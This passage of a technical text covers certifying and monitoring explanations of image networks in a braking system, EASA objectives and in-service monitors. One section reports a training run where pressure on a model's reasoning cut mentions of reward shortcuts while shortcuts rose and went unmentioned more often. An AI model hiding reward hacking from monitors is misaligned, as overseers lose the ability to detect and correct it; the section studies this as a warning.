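Chen and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using the kind of attack that Ghorbani and colleagues had introduced. The results for traffic signs were:

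| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images | Top 100 pixels kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% |
| On attacked images | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| With attribution penalty | 97.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| With both | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

The share of misread signs rose from 1.4% to 3.0% with the penalty, and to 4.3% with both methods, though Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very small. Ordinary training on attacked images accounts for about 15 of the 21 points gained, with a smaller loss of accuracy. The gains were larger for photographs of flowers. With both methods, the share of the top 1,000 pixels kept rose from 8% to 66%, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%.

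The training did not fully achieve its aim. On handwritten digits, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 times as large as the prediction error when training stopped, and deeper networks made the training unstable. For the braking system, a steadier heatmap would not justify doubling the number of misread scenes, so engineers need to see both the error rate and the heatmap's stability for every slice before they choose.

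### Certificates from random noise

These experiments show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, produce one for each pixel of a heatmap:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
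2. Run the explainer on every copy and label the top *K*% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Count how often each pixel receives each label.
4. Certify a pixel if the counts show, with 99.9% confidence, that one label would come up in more than a share *τ* = 75% of all such copies. Otherwise, leave the pixel grey.

The certified radius is

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*τ*) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10,

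where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Changing the image by a distance *R* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers a label's share from 75% to 50%, so up to that point the label keeps its majority. The guarantee applies to the majority labels and not to the heatmap of a single run.

A stricter *τ* gives a larger radius but needs more copies. If a label's true share is 95%, the chance that all 100 copies agree is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. That is more than the 0.1% that the confidence level allows, so even complete agreement among 100 copies cannot certify a pixel at *τ* = 95%.

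Anani and colleagues certified 12 explainers on five networks, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. Most of the gradient-based explainers left almost every pixel uncertified in heatmaps computed at the level of the input pixels. Two other explainers, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, did best. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules that preserve its total. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighted by the network's score for each masked image. Certifying one RISE heatmap with the 6,000 masks they used takes 600,000 runs of the network, which is feasible in a laboratory but too slow to do between two camera frames.

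### Guarantees for a set of features

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a different property. They show the network only the patches that an explanation selects, then reveal a few more and check whether the predicted class stays the same. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

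An earlier paper, *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), guarantees that the answer stays the same whichever patches are added, up to some number. It replaces the network with an average of the network's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image, in which each patch stays visible with probability *λ*. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2*λ*) added patches. At *λ* = 0.25, that is two of an image's 196 patches, and the averaged network is much less accurate than the original.

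Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often a random addition leaves the answer unchanged. With

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

random additions, the estimate lies within *ε* of the true rate with confidence 1 − *δ*. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, *N* is 738, whatever the size of the network. If all the additions leave the answer unchanged, 59 are enough to put the rate of harmful ones below 5%, as in the acceptance test.

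On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the method gave useful guarantees even for additions of up to 100 patches. LIME and SHAP selected more stable sets than the gradient explainers did, and every explainer beat a random selection. For text, the explainers' results were hard to distinguish. The guarantee is about how rare harmful additions are, so an attacker could still find one. As with other masking methods, the partly hidden images also lie outside any driving domain.

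### Explanations that provably fix the output

A formal explanation removes the element of chance. It is a set of features *A* such that, for a set *D* of permitted inputs,

if *x*′ is in *D* and agrees with *x* on every feature in *A*, then the model gives *x*′ the same output as *x*.

The set is minimal if leaving out any feature makes the statement false. To find such a set, a program starts with all the features in the explanation and tries freeing them one at a time. For each one, a solver searches for a permitted input that changes the output. If the solver proves that none exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise, it goes back into the explanation.

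The choice of *D* determines the length of the explanation. Suppose that a simplified braking system computes

score = 2*a* + *b* + *c*

and brakes if the score exceeds 2.5. Here *a* measures how well the image matches a lorry's outline, *b* is the brightness of the tail lamps and *c* is the contrast, all between 0 and 1. In one frame, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.8, so the score is 3.6 and the car brakes.

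If every value between 0 and 1 is possible, the outline alone does not determine the decision, because the score could fall to 2. The shortest explanations are then "outline and lamps" and "outline and contrast", which each guarantee a score of at least 2.8. Within the domain, even the thickest permitted fog leaves a lorry 50 m ahead with 61% of its contrast, so *c* is at least 0.61. The outline alone then guarantees a score of at least 2.61, so the explanation needs only one feature.

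A very narrow *D* makes the explanation useless. If each value can move by only 0.1, the score cannot fall below 3.2 and the shortest explanation is the empty set. The proof then shows that the decision is robust but identifies no reason for it.

Restricting the inputs can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, as conditional Shapley values do. If two distance sensors always agree within the domain, fixing the value of the unused one also fixes the output. Engineers can guard against this by including single-sensor faults in *D*, but this makes the explanations longer.

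For a camera image, *D* is much harder to write down. A solver needs a formula for the permitted pixel patterns, and nobody has one for "motorway at night in rain". If the free pixels can take any value, they can form another lorry or a clear road, so the explanation may have to include most of the image.

Network size is a second obstacle. Each ReLU can be on or off, so in the worst case a solver must check 2ᵏ combinations for *k* undecided units, or about 10³⁰ for 100 of them. Solvers rule out most combinations early, but the program also needs a separate proof for each feature it tests for release. For a 224 × 224 image, one proof per pixel at one minute each would take about 35 days. *VeriX* (2022) brought verified explanations to deep networks, and its successor, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), made them smaller and faster to compute, but the worst case is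 unchanged. Random smoothing avoids this problem because it only runs the network, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) lists its use with networks of any size as one of its main advantages.

### Fog is not a small distance

A certified radius of 0.10 is very small. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in 1,000 pixels. A radius of 0.10, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, allows a change of less than a tenth of a level in each value. If sensor noise changes every value by one level, the distance is √150,528/255 ≈ 1.5, about 15 times the certified radius.

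Fog changes an image by far more than the certified radius. At the domain's limit, it moves a pixel on a lorry 50 m ahead 39% of the way towards the brightness of the fog. If the pixel has a value of 0.3 and the fog 0.8, the pixel changes by about 0.2. A change of that size across the image is a distance of 78, almost 800 times the certified radius. A new camera that shifts the picture sideways by a few pixels can also produce a large distance, although a driver would see the same scene.

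Engineers can use sampling to cover these conditions if they give up a worst-case guarantee. Jin and colleagues' formula holds for any independent yes-or-no trials, so the engineers could draw 738 fog densities at random from the permitted range and apply each to the same frame. With 95% confidence, the share of heatmaps that change too much would be within 5 percentage points of the true rate for that frame. The result would still depend on how realistic the artificial fog was.

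A bound on stability does not show that an explanation is faithful. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at the last layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the pixels, they could certify nearly the whole heatmap. But the heatmaps had almost the same grid pattern for every image, so they contained almost no information. In a test with four photographs side by side, the heatmaps pointed to the correct photograph no more often than chance. They still passed a common faithfulness test, in which deleting the pixels they marked sharply lowered the network's confidence, probably because removing a grid of pixels disrupts any image.

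### Training explanations to look right

Training that rewards a better-looking explanation can make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

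Anyone monitoring only the text would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

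This was one small run that was not part of any released model, and the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The training also acted directly on the text, whereas Chen and colleagues' penalty discourages changes in an attribution without favouring any part of the image. The result is therefore weak evidence against training for stability. It is a stronger warning against rewarding heatmaps for marking lorries, or sentences for giving acceptable reasons, because a network can meet such a target without changing what it relies on. In Frye and colleagues' income model, for example, the Shapley value for sex vanished but the predictions barely changed.

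Engineers who train a network with an explanation target therefore need a check that played no part in the training. For the braking system, they could again remove the lorry and its shadow one at a time after retraining. If the heatmap has moved from the shadow to the lorry but removing the shadow still stops the car from braking, the training has changed only the heatmap.

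## Regulators' requirements and monitoring in service

Acceptance testing ends before a system enters service, and it cannot cover conditions that nobody thought of. The system therefore also needs ways to detect when its outputs or explanations are no longer reliable and to alert the user. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out numbered objectives for this in aviation. These objectives are early guidance and not yet binding.

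### EASA's objectives

The objectives that bear most directly on explanations and monitoring are these:

| Objective | What EASA asks of the applicant |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence the output deserves, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay inside the design domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the expected performance limits |
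| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the results of this monitoring and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation of each output relevant to the user's task is valid |
| EXP-18 | Give users procedures for responding to the domain and confidence monitors |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

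EASA's objectives EXP-11 to EXP-16 require explanations to be clear, relevant, suitably detailed and well timed. For each objective, EASA describes an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way for the applicant to show that the system meets it. EXP-17 is a single sentence, and EASA describes no means of compliance for it.

The applicant therefore has to define "valid". It could mean that the explanation is faithful to the model, or that its claims about the world are true. An applicant could also ask pilots whether heatmaps look right, but that would measure only plausibility. The applicant also has to choose the test, the slices and the acceptable share of misleading explanations. EASA names heatmaps and local approximations as possible methods for image networks, but describes this material as illustrative.

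EXP-12 also requires that users be able to judge from the explanation whether a decision was appropriate. A faithful heatmap may not make this possible, as with the lorry whose distance the network misjudges. The applicant therefore also needs to test users on both right and wrong decisions.

None of the monitoring objectives covers the explanation. A system's inputs, outputs and confidence could all stay within limits while its heatmap jumped between a lorry and the crash barrier.

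### The November 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA calls explainability a key element of the proposal because operators need to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Safety-related systems could not continue learning in service, so any change to the model would go through a documented process. This would also help with explanations, because the model in use would stay the same as the one engineers tested. EASA's description gives the purpose of explanations but no test of whether they are valid.

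The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system at the limits of its domain may stop responding or produce a made-up solution without alerting the user. A fluent explanation would make the made-up solution harder to spot.

The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The industry is also working on a standard, ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives its target date as December 2026.

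EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper that extends to operations where the user is remote or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August.

### Road vehicles and knowledge limits

Two documents from the standards body ISO are more relevant to the braking system. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the intended function is inadequate or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Braking for a bridge's shadow is an example of an inadequate function. If a persuasive explanation leads drivers to rely on the system too much, engineers could treat that as foreseeable misuse and include the explanation in the safety analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring in operation. Both documents mainly address how safely the vehicle behaves, and explanations are relevant only as far as they affect that.

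The US standards institute NIST includes "knowledge limits" among its four principles of explainable AI, meaning that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. EASA's EXP-05 and EXP-07 specify functions for monitoring these two conditions. NIST treats explanation accuracy as a separate principle, so a system that operates within its knowledge limits can still give inaccurate explanations.

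### A monitoring chain

For the braking system, engineers could check the domain, then the confidence and then the explanation before deciding what to show the driver.

A simple domain check tests the range of each parameter separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose, with invented figures, that image brightness and pixel noise have a correlation *ρ* of −0.9 in the training data, because the camera amplifies its signal in the dark. One frame is 1.5 standard deviations darker than average and also has 1.5 standard deviations less noise than average. Both values are well within range. The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes the correlation into account:

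*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²) = 45,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two deviations from average. For an equally dark frame with 1.5 standard deviations more noise than average, *D*² is only 2.4. If the values follow a normal distribution, just 1% of frames exceed 9.2, so the dark frame with little noise is very unusual. It might come from new camera software that smooths the image before the network receives it.

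With more parameters, there are too many combinations to cover. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension per parameter. Ten parameters with five bands each give 9,765,625 boxes, and a million frames can fill at most about a tenth of them. An empty box may be impossible, rare or overlooked, so a monitor that sounded an alarm for every empty box would probably sound too many alarms. Neither method detects a parameter that nobody measures, such as flashing emergency lights.

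A change in the mix of conditions shows up only over many journeys. If a tenth of journeys are expected to take place on wet nights, 1,000 independent journeys should include about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of 150 would clearly show that the mix had changed. EASA cites this kind of drift as an example of what the applicant should assess from service data.

The confidence check can catch a doubtful detection, but a high confidence score does not mean the explanation is sound. In the tail-lamp example, the gradient explanation reversed while the score stayed at 1.00.

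The car could check a heatmap by running a short version of the engineers' covering test, covering only the highest-ranked region and one other of equal size. It could check an explanatory sentence against radar, but it couldn't use the changed-sentence alarm from the fog study because that requires a clean copy of the image.

The results might lead to the following displays:

| Domain | Confidence | Explanation | What the driver sees |
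|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | High | Passes | "Braking because the lorry ahead is slowing" |
| Inside | Low | Passes | "Braking, possibly for a lorry ahead" |
| Inside | High or low | Fails | "Braking. Reason unavailable" |
| Outside | Any | Any | A warning to take over, with no reason for the braking |

These checks control only whether the car displays an explanation. Hiding the explanation does not make the car safe outside its domain, and a bad explanation does not justify cancelling the braking.

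The checks don't need to delay braking either. EASA sees no benefit in giving users real-time explanations in time-critical situations, so the car can brake first and generate the explanation afterwards. An explainer too slow to run 30 times a second may still be fast enough to run once after each braking.

### Attention maps as failure predictors

An unusual explanation may also signal that the system is about to fail. ThirdEye, a 2022 monitor for self-driving cars, is based on this idea. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes how ThirdEye turns each attention map, a heatmap of what the driving network responds to, into a suspiciousness score. One version averages the map's pixels. Another measures how badly an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, rebuilds the map. A score above a set threshold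 triggers an alarm.

An earlier monitor, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera image itself. An odd billboard could raise its score even if the driving network ignored the billboard. A score based on attention maps should avoid this problem. Neither monitor needs examples of failures for training. However, according to the 2024 paper, computing heatmaps continuously may take too much processing to be practical for monitoring a moving car.

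A more recent monitor, *OGAM* (2026), is for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. It measures how much of the model's attention falls on the gripper and on the objects named in the instruction, and stops the robot if the pattern departs from that of successful runs. Four models carried out all ten original instructions correctly, but their success rates on 130 rewordings ranged from 48% to 92%. The monitor detected 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. In one failure, attention moved to a plate and vanished from the bowl and drawer the robot was supposed to use.

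These detection rates are high, but some are based on few failures. The rewordings caused only 11 failures for the best model. Even if the monitor had caught all 11, its true miss rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. In most of the failures the monitor did not catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Such a monitor would also fail to catch the error if a braking system marked the right lorry but misjudged its distance.

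Attention maps should also be compared with simpler signals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) compared monitors by the probability that they rate a random failure higher than a random success. For a driving planner called VAD, this probability was 0.868 for a monitor that read the planner's internal activity and 0.924 for one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. For a network that draws road maps, it was 0.780 with internal activity and 0.825 with outputs alone. Advani did not test heatmaps, but the results suggest that engineers should first try a monitor that needs no explainer.

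*EvoEye* (2026) uses signals passed between the modules of a driving system instead of attention maps. In two simulated scenarios, it detected 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points more of the dangerous cases than the best alternative, at a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames. Each check took about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### The cost of alarms and of silence

At 30 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate per frame produces 5,400 false positives an hour. Many would belong to the same alarm, so the number of separate alarms per hour is a better measure of what a driver would experience.

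*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured alarms in this way for four planners, counting the occasions when a planned path would have led to a collision. The best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of these occasions, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The test data covered only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. *BATON* (2026) used that rate for models that predict when a driver will take over from an automated system, and the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers.

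The rarer a system's errors are, the larger the share of its monitor's alarms that are false. If a system makes an error once in 1,000 encounters, and its monitor catches 90% of errors but gives a false alarm in 5% of other cases, fewer than one in fifty alarms will be genuine. EASA warns that unreliable interaction can lead users to turn a system off.

Withholding an explanation is less disruptive than sounding an alarm, but the driver loses some sound explanations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 explanations are misleading, and that the explanation check rejects 80% of these and 5% of the sound ones. The car then withholds about 88 explanations, more than half of them sound. Ten of the explanations it still shows are misleading, which reduces the misleading share from 5% to 1.1%. But if the check uses the same camera image as the network, those ten may occur mostly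 when the system itself is wrong. If the system braked wrongly 20 times and all ten occurred in those cases, the driver would be misled in half of them.

A blank display is also ambiguous, because the driver cannot tell whether the system has withheld an explanation or detected nothing. The message "Reason unavailable" avoids this ambiguity but does not tell the driver what to do. Pilots can practise a response in training, as EXP-18 requires. Most drivers get no such training, so the message may need to include an instruction, such as "Watch the road ahead".

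### Records for an accident investigator

After an accident, an investigator may need to know what the driver saw and whether the explanation was faithful. EASA wants recordings detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs and its interactions with its user. On an aircraft, the memory holding these recordings also has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power.

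EASA does not list what it takes to reproduce an explanation. For the braking system, the record would need to include:

- the images as the network received them, with their timestamps
- the exact versions of the network, the explainer and their settings
- the output that the explainer was asked to explain
- the random seeds, and any baseline image or background data
- the results of each check and the thresholds in force
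- the explanation on the display, or a note that the car withheld it, and what the driver did next

Compressing the images would save space but could change the heatmaps, as it did in Repetto and colleagues' tests on retinal scans. Uncompressed colour video from one camera, at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second, takes up about 187 megabytes a second, or 5.6 gigabytes per half-minute. The car could keep overwriting a short recording and save it after an accident or hard braking.

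EASA's guidance calls for recording whenever the system is operating. A recorder that starts only when the car brakes would miss cases where the car should have braked but did not. The manufacturer also needs to archive every released version of the network and explainer, so that an investigator can rerun an explanation after an update has replaced the software that produced it.

If the random seed is missing, the investigator can rerun a randomised explainer many times to see how much its explanations vary, but cannot recover the one the driver saw. The record should therefore include the displayed heatmap or sentence. The copy shows only what the explainer produced, so the investigator still has to test that explanation by altering the recorded images and rerunning the network.
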